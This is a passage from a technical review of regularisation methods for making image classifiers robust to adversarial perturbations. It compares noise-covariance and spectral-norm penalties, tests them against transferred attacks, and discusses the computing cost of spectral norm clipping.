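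$$\psi(x+\xi)\approx\psi(x)+\nabla\psi^{\top}\xi+\tfrac12\,\xi^{\top}H\,\xi$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\psi$. Averaged over the noise, the middle term vanishes because $\xi$ has mean zero, and the last becomes $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$. By the chain rule,

$$H=\frac{\nabla^2\phi_y}{\phi_y}-\nabla\psi\,\nabla\psi^{\top}$$

Roth and colleagues drop the first part. For an ideal classifier it averages to zero over the data, since the class probabilities always sum to 1 and their second derivatives therefore sum to 0. Noise then raises the expected loss by

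$$\Omega=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\psi^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla\psi\big]$$

Adding $\lambda\Omega$ to the loss approximates training on noisy images without generating any. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, $\Omega$ reduces to an ordinary penalty on the length of the gradient. The approximation is accurate only when the perturbations are small and the classifier is already close to ideal.

For large images, Roth and colleagues simplify $\Sigma$ by assuming that the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them. With wrap-around borders, such a matrix has waves as its singular vectors, like a convolution, and the penalty becomes

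$$\Omega=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{u,v}s(u,v)\,|g(u,v)|^2\Big]$$

where $s(u,v)$ is the noise's strength at each frequency and $g(u,v)$ the gradient's coefficient there. Noise with long-range correlations varies slowly across the image, so $s$ is largest at low frequencies and the penalty makes the network less sensitive to them. This is the opposite of the low-frequency penalties above, which leave sensitivity to low frequencies alone.

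Roth and colleagues tested this with random noise on CIFAR-10. The correlation between the noise at two pixels fell off as $e^{-r/\zeta}$ with their distance $r$, for decay lengths $\zeta$ from 1 to 16 pixels. They drew 100 noise patterns for each test image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 100. At a decay length of 16, the structured penalty gave over 25% higher accuracy than the plain gradient penalty, averaged over five runs. As the decay length shrank, the two penalties converged, as expected from the formula.

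They repeated the test with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was 65.8% with the structured penalty, 57.9% with training on noisy images, 48.7% with the plain gradient penalty and 46.5% with ordinary training. The plain penalty, which treats all frequencies alike, barely improved on ordinary training against this slowly varying noise.

This is the best evidence among these studies that a penalty can reduce weakness to low-frequency patterns. However, the test favoured the penalty, which appears to have used the covariance of the same noise used in the test. The test also used the worst of 100 random patterns, which is a much weaker attack than one that follows the network's gradient.

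Against PGD, the structure made no difference. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy and accuracy under ten PGD steps were:

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 17.0% |
| Weight decay | 84.3% | 11.0% |
| Plain gradient penalty | 80.3% | 46.7% |
| Structured penalty | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 81.8% | 57.8% |

For these runs, the structured penalty took its covariance from the signs of the loss gradients during training. Versions based on the gradients themselves or on attacks scored about the same. In all of them, pixel correlations disappeared within a short distance, so $\Sigma$ was close to the identity. Adversarial training was better on both measures. At 8/255, with its strength set low enough to preserve clean accuracy, the structured penalty scored 10.0%, slightly below the 11.2% for ordinary training.

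### A penalty based on image similarity

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, use neither a frequency band nor a gradient. Earlier researchers had made networks more robust by training them to judge the similarity of images as the visual cortex of a mouse does. Attias and his co-authors found that the mouse data closely followed plain pixel similarity and replaced the recordings with a simple rule. For each pair of images $i$ and $j$, the target $T_{ij}$ is close to 1 if their pixel similarity exceeds a threshold, usually 0.8, close to −1 if it is below minus the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is

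$$\sum_{i\ne j}\big(\operatorname{arctanh}S_{ij}-\operatorname{arctanh}T_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of the network's internal values for the two images. Nearly identical images should produce nearly identical internal values, images that are close to each other's negatives should produce opposite ones, and all remaining pairs should produce unrelated ones.

A ResNet-18 with this penalty was more robust to random noise and to the Boundary Attack, which starts from a large perturbation and shrinks it while keeping the image misclassified. It performed as well as the version based on mouse data. It did not resist SimBA, an attack that changes one pixel or cosine wave at a time and keeps each change that lowers the network's confidence. Attias and colleagues accepted settings that kept at least 90% of the original clean accuracy, so clean accuracy could have fallen by several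 points.

The smallest perturbations that fooled networks trained with the penalty contained relatively more low frequencies, and the gains on damaged images were largest for high-frequency damage. Although the penalty has no explicit frequency term, it produced the same shift as the penalties designed to cause it.

### What a designer must know in advance

None of Jacobian regularisation, the pixel-similarity penalty and learned masks requires an assumption about the attack. Learned masks, however, keep whatever frequencies help on the training images, which can include ones that are easy to exploit. Without an assumption about the attack, a plain gradient penalty acts mostly on high and middle frequencies, because only a small fraction of frequencies are low. This may be why it barely helped against long-range noise.

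Choosing a frequency band requires knowledge of both the data and the attack. The middle-band penalty did best against single waves on CIFAR-10 but did worse than no penalty on SVHN. Krishnamachari and colleagues recommend choosing the band by cross-validation if labelled images from the intended setting are available, and otherwise from prior knowledge of which frequencies matter. That is sensible for blur or fog, which stay the same whichever band is chosen, but an attacker can look for the band in which the network is still weak.

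The structured penalty needs more information than the others, a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and it gave the largest benefit against low-frequency perturbations when that matrix was right. Running PGD on an ordinary network is not enough to obtain this matrix, because the resulting perturbations have short-range correlations and give a penalty close to the plain one. The designer has to choose $\Sigma$ deliberately to protect against low-frequency perturbations. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix would keep some penalty on every other frequency in case that choice is wrong.

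## Tests with attacks transferred from another network

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one network, the surrogate, and applies it to another, the target. Regularising the target might weaken the attack by making the target harder to fool in general, or by making it sensitive to different patterns than the surrogate is. The attack's success also depends on how the attacker regularised the surrogate, and studies that seem to contradict each other often used different kinds of surrogate.

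### Transferred PGD against the four regularisers

For each regulariser, Kanai and colleagues trained a second network with the same settings but different random starting weights. They computed PGD perturbations on this surrogate and tested them on the original network. The penalties had the strengths that gave the best average accuracy against single waves, except that the clipping cap was 1 for MNIST and SVHN. They tried three budgets per dataset. At the middle one, accuracy in percent was:

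| Dataset and budget | None | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 65.9 | 48.9 | 66.5 | 76.3 | 71.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 19.7 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 30.1 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 18.6 | 36.6 |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 54.4 | 40.5 | 52.8 | 49.1 | 46.4 |

Spectral norm clipping raised accuracy by 33 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Absum raised it by about 10 points on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its 2-point gain on CIFAR-100 is too small to trust from single runs. L1 made almost no difference anywhere. Weight decay lowered accuracy by 14 to 17 points on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the network with weight decay classified 0.02% of the images correctly, compared with 12.2% for the network with no penalty.

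On CIFAR-10, the ranking was similar at the other budgets. At 6/255, clipping kept 24.3% accuracy, Absum 8.6% and no penalty 3.2%. On SVHN, the network with no penalty did best at all three budgets.

Kanai and colleagues conclude that improving robustness to single waves can also improve robustness to transferred attacks, and suggest that shared sensitivity to waves helps attacks to transfer. The CIFAR-10 results fit this, since clipping and Absum came first and second in both tests. The results on the other datasets fit less well. On SVHN, weight decay, L1 and Absum all raised average accuracy under waves but lowered it under transferred PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, weight decay and Absum both averaged 83.1% under waves, but differed by 27 points under transferred PGD. Sensitivity to waves is therefore at most one of several reasons why attacks transfer.

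### How much depends on the surrogate

These comparisons are confounded because every surrogate had the same penalty as its target. The clipped CIFAR-10 network was tested on perturbations computed on another clipped network, and the network with no penalty was tested on perturbations computed on another network with no penalty. Kanai and colleagues chose matched surrogates to approximate the worst case for the target. But the attack then changes along with the target, so higher accuracy can come from either a more robust target or a weaker attack.

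If a perturbation that fails on the surrogate also fails on the target, then roughly

$$\text{share of images that fool the target}\approx\text{share that fool the surrogate}\times\text{transfer rate}$$

Kanai and colleagues do not report transfer rates, but in five cases they also attacked a penalised network directly at the same penalty strength, which allows a rough estimate. The last column below shows the accuracy lost under the transferred attack divided by the accuracy lost under the direct one. This estimate assumes that the surrogate and target are equally vulnerable to direct attack.

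| Dataset and budget | Regulariser | Accuracy, direct PGD | Accuracy, transferred PGD | Estimated transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | None | 6.1 | 65.9 | 36% |
| | Absum | 0.9 | 76.3 | 23% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | None | 1.0 | 19.7 | 79% |
| | Weight decay | 2.2 | 3.5 | 99% |
| | L1 | 1.6 | 18.4 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | None | 0.2 | 15.9 | 83% |
| | Clipping | 13.4 | 48.9 | 53% |
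| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | None | 2.0 | 16.7 | 79% |
| | Clipping | 7.0 | 36.6 | 47% |

The MNIST result is the best evidence that Absum reduces a weakness that networks share. Direct PGD fooled the Absum network slightly more often than the network with no penalty, so a weak attack on the surrogate cannot explain the higher accuracy under transfer. Perturbations that fooled one Absum network fooled the other less often. But the result comes from one small network, with one run per setting. The same comparison is not possible for Absum on CIFAR-10, because the direct-attack test used a penalty a million times weaker than the transfer test.

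Weight decay did the reverse on Fashion-MNIST, where almost every perturbation that fooled one network also fooled its twin.

Clipping appears to have helped on CIFAR-10 in two ways, by making direct PGD fool the surrogate less often and by lowering the transfer rate. At a transfer rate of 83%, the first effect alone would have given an accuracy of about 26%. The rest of the rise to 48.9% comes from the lower transfer rate.

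### Clipping can raise the transfer rate

In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) trained groups of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using FastClip to cap the spectral norm of every convolutional and fully connected layer. They then computed 50-step PGD perturbations on each network and tested them on the other two. Tightening the cap made each network more robust on its own but increased the transfer rate between networks, both with and without batch normalisation.

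They suggest that clipping leaves less room for networks to differ, so separately trained ones become more alike. They also prove a bound. Suppose that moving an image by a distance $d$ changes the loss of network $F$ or $G$ by at most $Ld$. If $x'$ is an image altered by at most $\varepsilon$, and $R$ is the average loss, then

$$|R_F(x')-R_G(x')|\le 2L\varepsilon+|R_F(x)-R_G(x)|$$

Tighter clipping tends to lower $L$, so the two networks must have more similar losses on the altered images. This only weakly supports a higher transfer rate, because the losses are also similar when the perturbation fools neither network. The authors call the effect a conjecture and rely on their experiments.

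A higher transfer rate doesn't necessarily mean that more attacks succeed. Suppose an attack fools an unclipped surrogate on 90% of images, and 80% of those successes transfer to an unclipped target. The attack then fools the target on about 72% of images. If clipping reduces the success rate on the surrogate to 50% and raises the transfer rate to 90%, the attack fools the clipped target on only about 45% of images.

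This explains how clipping could raise both the transfer rate and the target's accuracy, but it does not fully reconcile the two studies, because the clipped networks of Kanai and colleagues had lower estimated transfer rates than those without clipping. The budget may explain part of the difference. At 4/255, direct PGD failed on 13% of the test images for the clipped CIFAR-10 network, so many of the successful perturbations were probably only just strong enough, and such perturbations transfer poorly. The gap narrows as the budget grows, and at 6/255 the estimated transfer rate is between 73% and 85% with clipping and about 97% with no penalty. The LOTOS paper does not state its budget. The two studies also clipped different layers with different algorithms.

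### Testing every target against the same surrogates

The LOTOS experiments include the comparison missing from the Absum study, since they attack clipped and unclipped targets from the same surrogates. The targets were ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks without batch normalisation, which classify an image by combining the networks' outputs. The accuracies below count only images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack:

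| Surrogate | Unclipped target | Target clipped to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 19.3 | 39.0 |
| Clipped to 1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

Clipping the target doubled its accuracy against attacks from an unclipped surrogate but made no difference against attacks from a clipped one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also tried surrogates with caps of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Across all surrogates, the lowest accuracy was 13.1% for the unclipped ensemble and 12.9% for the clipped one.

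In these experiments, clipping the target protected it only against attackers who hadn't clipped their surrogate, which is just as easy to do. Using ensembles probably matters little. Averaged over the two kinds of surrogate, a single unclipped network scored 16.1% and a single clipped one 26.2%, nearly the same as the corresponding ensembles of three.

The table also shows that a matched surrogate does not always produce the strongest attack. Every clipped surrogate reduced the unclipped ensemble's accuracy more than the unclipped surrogate did. Kanai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with no penalty might also have scored below 15.9% against a clipped surrogate, which would widen clipping's lead. But the networks with Absum or weight decay might have scored lower too. A fair comparison would attack each target with examples from several kinds of surrogate and report its lowest accuracy.

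### Training networks to differ

To counteract the higher transfer rate, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues add a penalty that makes the networks in an ensemble sensitive to different patterns. Let $A$ and $B$ be the matrices of the same layer in two networks, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ the input patterns of length 1 that each amplifies most. The penalty for this pair of layers is

$$\max(\|Av_B\|-m,\,0)+\max(\|Bv_A\|-m,\,0)$$

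The number $m$ is the most that one network may amplify the other's worst pattern without a penalty. The researchers chose 0.8, with every layer clipped to 1, because much smaller values made the individual networks less accurate and less robust.

For a one-channel convolution with wrap-around borders, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are waves, so the penalty depends on the filters' frequency responses. Two averaging filters both respond most to uniform brightness, so the penalty would push their responses apart. An averaging filter and a Laplacian scaled to a peak response of 1 would incur no penalty. The averaging filter reduces the checkerboard, the pattern to which the Laplacian responds most, to 0.11 of its strength, and the Laplacian removes uniform brightness.

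A layer strongly amplifies many patterns, but the method penalises only the strongest one. This is meant to work because small filters respond similarly to nearby frequencies, so reducing the response to one wave also reduces it for its neighbours. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turn this into a bound for one-channel layers. Their proof assumes that the waves the other layer amplifies most have neighbouring frequencies, which isn't always true. For example, a one-row filter with weights 1, 0, 1 responds equally strongly to uniform brightness and to one-pixel stripes. In practice, penalising the 15 strongest patterns instead of one lowered the transfer rate by less than one additional percentage point.

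Within ensembles, the penalty lowered the transfer rate by about 20%. It had little effect when it used random vectors instead of the most amplified patterns, so the choice of pattern matters. Applying the penalty only to the first convolution layer worked about as well as applying it to all of them, so it can be used in ensembles of networks with different architectures.

The next table gives accuracy in percent under attacks from surrogates outside the ensemble, averaged over clipped and unclipped ones:

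| Ensemble | Ordinary | Clipped | Clipped, with LOTOS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3 networks, batch normalisation | 30.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 3 networks, batch normalisation | 15.2 | 18.9 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 networks, no normalisation | 16.4 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 networks, no normalisation | 17.0 | 27.5 | 45.1 |

With batch normalisation, clipping accounts for most of the improvement and the new penalty adds only about one point. Clean accuracy falls by less than one point. Without normalisation, the penalty helps much more, especially with nine networks. Adding more ordinary or clipped networks without the penalty barely helps. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute the difference to normalisation, which makes clipping and the computed patterns less accurate.

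The penalty can also be combined with TRS, an earlier method that trains the networks of an ensemble to have smoother losses and less similar input gradients. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under attack from 30.8% with TRS alone to 41.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. With adversarial training the gain was much smaller, from 60.1% to 61.7%, and results varied by about one point between runs. Adversarial training alone thus protected an ensemble far more than clipping and the orthogonality penalty did.

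### Gradient size and alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer a way to separate the effects of the surrogate and the target. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image and $\hat g$ that of the surrogate's. With a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, the best small perturbation against the surrogate is $\varepsilon\hat g/\|\hat g\|$. To a first approximation, it raises the target's loss by

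$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top}g}{\|\hat g\|}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The target is therefore easier to fool if its own gradient is large and if the surrogate's gradient points in a similar direction. In a direct attack the two gradients are the same, so $\cos\theta=1$ and only the size matters.

The same inner product can be written as a sum over waves. Two networks have closely aligned gradients only if they are sensitive to the same waves with the same sideways shift. If both are sensitive to eight-cycle stripes, their gradients can still be unaligned when the stripes that damage one network are shifted a quarter of a cycle from those that damage the other. This may be one reason robustness to waves does not predict robustness to transferred attacks very well.

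A regulariser can affect both gradient size and alignment. Demontis and colleagues expect strongly regularised targets to have smaller gradients and so be harder to fool. They also expect strongly regularised surrogates to produce better attacks, because their loss varies less from one training set to another. An attack on a surrogate with an irregular loss can get stuck at a local maximum that exists only in that surrogate.

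They tested this on MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9, training the surrogate and target on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeating the experiment ten times. They used support vector machines, other linear classifiers and fully connected networks with two hidden layers, each with strong and weak regularisation. For the neural networks, strong regularisation meant a weight decay of 0.01 and weak meant none. With every learning algorithm, the strongly regularised version was significantly less vulnerable to direct attack and significantly better as a surrogate. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data worked nearly as well. Experiments on detecting Android malware gave similar results.

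The finding about surrogates fits the LOTOS results, in which attacks made on clipped surrogates did more damage to the unclipped ensemble. It may also explain why weight decay did so badly on Fashion-MNIST in the matched tests of Kanai and colleagues. The penalty may have helped the attack more than it helped the target.

The finding about targets is less well supported for convolutional networks under transferred attacks. The significance test for targets used direct attacks, which do not depend on alignment, and the neural networks in these experiments were fully connected. Batch normalisation also undoes much of weight decay's effect on the size of the output, so stronger decay may not shrink a ResNet's gradients in the same way.

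### Surrogates with a different penalty from the target

If a penalty changes the direction of a network's gradients, attacks computed on a surrogate with a different penalty might be less effective. In *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning*, Chen and Vorobeychik (2018) tested ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with L1 and L2 penalties, each at five strengths. All the networks had a clean accuracy above 89%. Attacks transferred poorly between networks with different penalties or penalty strengths, and they conclude that regularisation can play a crucial role in transferability.

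Another experiment by Chen and Vorobeychik undermines that conclusion. They trained three networks with practically identical L2 strengths (5, 4.999999 and 4.9999999), and attacks transferred poorly between these too. The low transfer must therefore come largely from retraining the network rather than from changing the penalty. Chen and Vorobeychik suggest that retrained networks learn different features.

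The reported results use DeepFool, which also makes low transfer likely because it looks for a perturbation just large enough to fool the surrogate. The perturbed image stays close to the surrogate's class boundary, so another network with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. Demontis and colleagues avoided this by using the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

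Chen and Vorobeychik found that perturbations computed on an ensemble of networks fooled regularised networks outside the ensemble more often than equally large perturbations computed on a single network. The success rate rose as the ensemble grew. A developer therefore cannot rely on an unusual penalty to stop transferred attacks, since the attacker can include several kinds of network in the ensemble.

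### Does weaker regularisation help?

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, seem to contradict Demontis and colleagues. They found that *less* regularisation made networks more robust to transferred attacks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying one training setting at a time, and attacked 1,000 images with a budget of 8/255. The attack used ten surrogates with various architectures. For comparison, they also ran SquareAttack, a query attack that tries random square patches, with a limit of 500 queries per image. The table gives selected results in percent, averaged over three runs:

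| Setting | Value | Clean | Transferred attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.000001 | 88 | 16 | 27 |
| | 0.000002 | 88 | 27 | 28 |
| | 0.000004 | 87 | 41 | 26 |
| | 0.000008 | 89 | 18 | 23 |
| | 0.0001 | 94 | 1 | 32 |
| | 0.0005 (default) | 95 | 0 | 28 |
| | 0.002 | 93 | 0 | 33 |
| | 0.01 | 79 | 11 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| | 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
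| | 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| | 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| | 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 |

At commonly used weight decay strengths, the transferred attack fooled the network on nearly every image. With very weak decay, accuracy under attack rose to between 16% and 41%. The 41% is probably partly luck, since the neighbouring strengths gave 27% and 18%. Lower learning rates had a steadier effect, and increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised accuracy from 0% to 27%.

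Zimmer and Karame explain this by smoothness, meaning how slowly a network's input gradient changes from one image to a nearby one. They argue that weak regularisation produces less smooth networks, and that attacks from smooth surrogates transfer poorly to these. They support this with an upper bound on transfer. Apart from a similar term for the surrogate, the bound is

$$\frac{\xi}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\big(1+\sqrt{(1+S)/2}\big)-\sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

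where $\xi$ is the target's average loss, $\ell_{\min}$ its smallest loss on any wrong label, $B$ the largest size of its gradient, $S$ the greatest similarity between its gradients and the surrogate's, and $\sigma$ its greatest curvature. A less smooth target has a larger $\sigma$, which makes the denominator smaller and the bound *larger*. The formula therefore does not support the claim that lower smoothness by itself reduces transfer. A lower similarity $S$ would reduce the bound, so that part of the argument has to explain the result.

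The measurements do show lower similarity. With a surrogate trained at the default learning rate of 0.1, the median cosine between its gradients and the target's was about 0.25 for targets trained at high rates, and it approached 0 as the target's rate fell. The query attack, which needs no surrogate, provides further evidence. The network trained at a rate of 0.0001 was among the most robust to transferred attacks, but it kept only 13% accuracy under the query attack, half that of the default network. This network is therefore easy to fool, but not with the perturbations that fool the surrogates.

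All ten surrogates used the default training settings, including a weight decay of 0.0005, so they were trained more like the default target than like the weakly regularised targets. Similarity of settings would also explain why accuracy under attack rises at both ends of the weight decay range. The matched tests of Kanai and colleagues support this explanation. Their CIFAR-10 network without weight decay was attacked using a surrogate also trained without it, and did slightly worse than the network with weight decay.

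However, similarity of settings does not fully explain the results. A learning rate of 0.4 and a weight decay of 0.002 both differ from the defaults, but neither gave any protection. Clean accuracy is a better guide. In these experiments, no single ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 93% or more kept more than 12% accuracy under the transferred attack. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues cite earlier work that found that class boundaries become more similar as networks become more accurate, which would make attacks transfer better.

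The weakly regularised networks may also have trained for less time, because Zimmer and Karame stopped training when a network no longer improved. Training took an average of 41 epochs with the settings they finally recommend, compared with 186 with the defaults. Kanai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without weight decay for 350 epochs and reached 93.5% clean accuracy, well above the 88% here with almost no decay. Some of the protection may therefore come from incomplete training rather than from weak decay itself.

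These results need not conflict with those of Demontis and colleagues, because weak regularisation can make the target's gradient larger and still reduce the damage from a particular surrogate by changing the gradient's direction. To test whether weak regularisation protects a network, researchers would have to attack it using surrogates that are also weakly regularised. Zimmer and Karame kept their surrogates fixed, but an attacker could easily add a few weakly regularised networks to the ten.

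They obtained their highest accuracies under attack by dividing the training data among several networks and averaging the outputs. With default settings, seven networks trained on separate sevenths of CIFAR-10 had 63% accuracy under the transferred attack, while seven networks each trained on all the data had 0%. Here too, the more robust ensemble was less accurate on clean images (86% compared with 96%) and less like the surrogates, which were presumably trained on the full training set.

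On ImageNet, the trade-off was poor. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under the transferred attack from 11% to 21% but reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 56%.

Zimmer and Karame also tried 100 combinations of all four settings to find networks that resist both transfer and query attacks. Their best single network had an accuracy of 87% on clean data, 51% under the transferred attack and 30% under the query attack. Adversarial training was clearly more effective, particularly against the query attack, with accuracies of about 86%, 69% and 68%, but Zimmer and Karame stress that it can take up to 40 GPU hours per model.

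### Stronger transfer attacks

These last experiments use an attack called Common Weakness, which is a much more demanding test than the PGD that Kanai and colleagues used in 2019. PGD raises the loss of one surrogate, whereas Common Weakness searches for a perturbation that works on all its surrogates and lies in a flat region of high loss, where small differences between networks matter less. It also doesn't need a surrogate with the same architecture and training as the target.

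Common Weakness and attacks computed on a single network have not been compared directly on the same targets, but the ImageNet results suggest a large difference. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, Common Weakness reduced a normally trained ResNet's accuracy from 69% to 11%, so the network lost more than four-fifths of its correct answers. In the 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues, an attack with many small gradient steps, computed on one ResNet-50 with twice that budget, fooled VGG-16 on only 36.5% of images. The targets and surrogates differ, so this is only a rough guide to the gain.

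Weight decay appears to be the only one of the four regularisers tested against an attack this strong, and it gave no protection at its usual settings. Clipping's 48.9% on CIFAR-10 is probably too optimistic, because it comes from a single surrogate at 4/255 and fell by half at 6/255.

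## Measured computing cost

On CIFAR-10, spectral norm clipping protected networks better than Absum did against both single-wave perturbations and transferred PGD attacks. Kanai and colleagues proposed Absum largely because clipping was slow. In their 2019 timings, an epoch with clipping took about ten times as long as one with Absum, mostly because of how clipping was coded. A newer method of limiting the spectral norm takes less than three times as long as weight decay on CIFAR-10 and about 5% longer on ImageNet.

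### Operations per layer

Take a layer with $c$ channels in and out, $h$ by $h$ filters and an $n$ by $n$ input. Weight decay, L1 and Absum each visit every weight once or twice, so their cost grows as $c^2h^2$. The exact method of Sedghi and colleagues transforms every filter into its responses at all $n^2$ frequencies, then factorises a $c$ by $c$ matrix at each frequency to find its singular values. This cost grows as

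$$c^2n^2(c+\log n)$$

For a convolutional layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, 3 by 3 filters and a 32 by 32 input, a weight penalty needs about 37,000 operations. Exact clipping needs about 290 million, almost 8,000 times as many, and about 270 million of those come from the factorisations. Both figures leave out constant factors, which are large for factorisations.

Deeper layers usually have twice the channels and half the width of the layers before them. Each such change quadruples the computation needed for a weight penalty and doubles that for the factorisations, but leaves the computation for the convolution itself unchanged.

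These counts are small compared with the arithmetic in training. The example layer needs about 38 million multiplications to process one image and roughly three times that when training also computes the gradients, or about 14 billion for a batch of 128 images. A weight penalty adds almost nothing to this total. Exact clipping adds 2%, or 0.02% if it runs once every 100 steps. Even if constant factors made clipping take 100 times as many operations, arithmetic alone could not explain a tenfold slowdown.

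### The 2019 timings

Kanai and colleagues timed a ResNet-18 on 32 by 32 images, using one V100 graphics processor. Absum was about ten times faster per epoch than clipping once every 100 steps. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the network has only two convolution layers and the images are smaller, all the regularisers took about the same time.

With batches of 128, an epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 steps and therefore about four clippings. If the clippings account for all the extra time, each one took longer than two epochs of ordinary training. The clipping code did its Fourier transforms and factorisations in NumPy, which runs on the CPU and leaves the GPU idle, and Kanai and colleagues note that these calculations were difficult to parallelise. The factor of ten therefore reflects this implementation more than clipping in general.

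They also timed a forward and backward pass for a single image at widths from 32 to 1,024 pixels. Absum's time grew much as the standard penalties' did, but clipping became so slow that they could not time it above a width of 256. Memory is also an obstacle at these sizes. At a width of 512, the frequency matrices of one 64-channel layer at full resolution contain about a billion complex numbers, or 17 gigabytes in double precision. Timing one image at a time also overstates how much clipping would slow training, because clipping adds the same time to each step for one image as for 128.

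### Power iteration on the layer itself

A cap on the spectral norm requires only the largest singular value, and power iteration finds it without computing the others. It starts with a random input $x$ and repeats

$$x\leftarrow\frac{A^{\top}Ax}{\|A^{\top}Ax\|}$$

Each round strengthens the patterns that the layer amplifies most, relative to the rest. There is no need to construct the matrix $A$, because $A^{\top}Ax$ is the gradient of half the squared length of the layer's output, after subtracting the output for a zero input. Ordinary training software can compute that gradient for any padding and stride.

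The second-largest singular value is often very close to the largest, which slows the search for the exact pattern. For example, the Laplacian amplifies the checkerboard 8 times and a neighbouring wave 7.96 times, so each round reduces the neighbour's relative strength by only 1%. But it amplifies any mixture of the two almost eightfold, so the norm can be estimated well long before the exact pattern is found.

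FastClip, the clipping method of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, saves further time by reusing the pattern from the previous training step. The weights change little between steps, so after ten initial rounds, one round per step is enough to follow the largest singular value. That round adds about as much arithmetic as one more image in each batch. FastClip adjusts the weights every 100 steps, as Kanai and colleagues did.

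Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared FastClip with four earlier methods on convolution layers with different filter sizes, padding and strides, all with a target norm of 1. Only FastClip reached the target in every case. For methods that assume wrap-around borders, the errors grew as the number of channels or the filter size increased. On CIFAR-10, FastClip was much faster per epoch than the two most accurate alternatives, and its running time grew by a smaller factor between ResNet-18 and a larger network.

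### Gram iteration

Power iteration has two drawbacks. It depends on a random start, and it approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm. Blaise Delattre and colleagues avoid both with Gram iteration, which they introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. They replace a matrix $G$ by $G^*G$, where $G^*$ is its conjugate transpose, and repeat. Every round squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates. After $t$ rounds, starting from $G_0=G$, the bound is

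$$\sigma(G)\le\|G_t\|_F^{1/2^{t}}$$

For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, the Frobenius norm is 1.345, and four rounds of Gram iteration bring this estimate of the largest singular value down to 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and then 1.001. Power iteration, starting from an equal mix of the two singular vectors, reaches only 0.990 after five rounds. On random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, Delattre and colleagues needed fewer than 15 rounds of Gram iteration for full numerical precision, which regularisation rarely requires, while power iteration sometimes took 5,000.

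For a convolution layer, the method applies the iteration to the matrices at all frequencies in parallel and takes the largest result. The operation count grows as it does for exact factorisation, but the operations are now matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly.

This version assumes wrap-around borders and a stride of 1. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* extends it to zero padding by convolving the filters with themselves instead of multiplying frequency matrices. The result is still a guaranteed upper bound, and it no longer depends on the image size. But over four rounds the filters grow from 3×3 to 5×5, 9×9, 17×17 and 33×33, so memory use rises quickly.

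### Bounds from the weights alone

Computing an upper bound that depends only on the filter weights takes less computation. *Fantastic Four* (2019) rearranges a layer's weights into four different matrices and takes the smallest of their spectral norms, multiplied by $h$, as the bound. The bound was at most 1.5 times the exact norm in every layer tested except the first.

Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, prove a bound that is never looser. They treat the weights as a four-dimensional array $K$ and multiply it by four vectors of length 1, one each for the output channels, input channels, rows and columns. The largest value they can obtain in this way is $\|K\|_\sigma$, and for $h$ by $h$ filters

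$$\|K\|_\sigma\le\sigma(A)\le h\,\|K\|_\sigma$$

The response at one frequency is the product of the weights with one wave down the rows and another across the columns, each a vector of length $\sqrt h$. The upper bound comes from maximising over all vectors of that length instead of only waves, which cannot lower the maximum.

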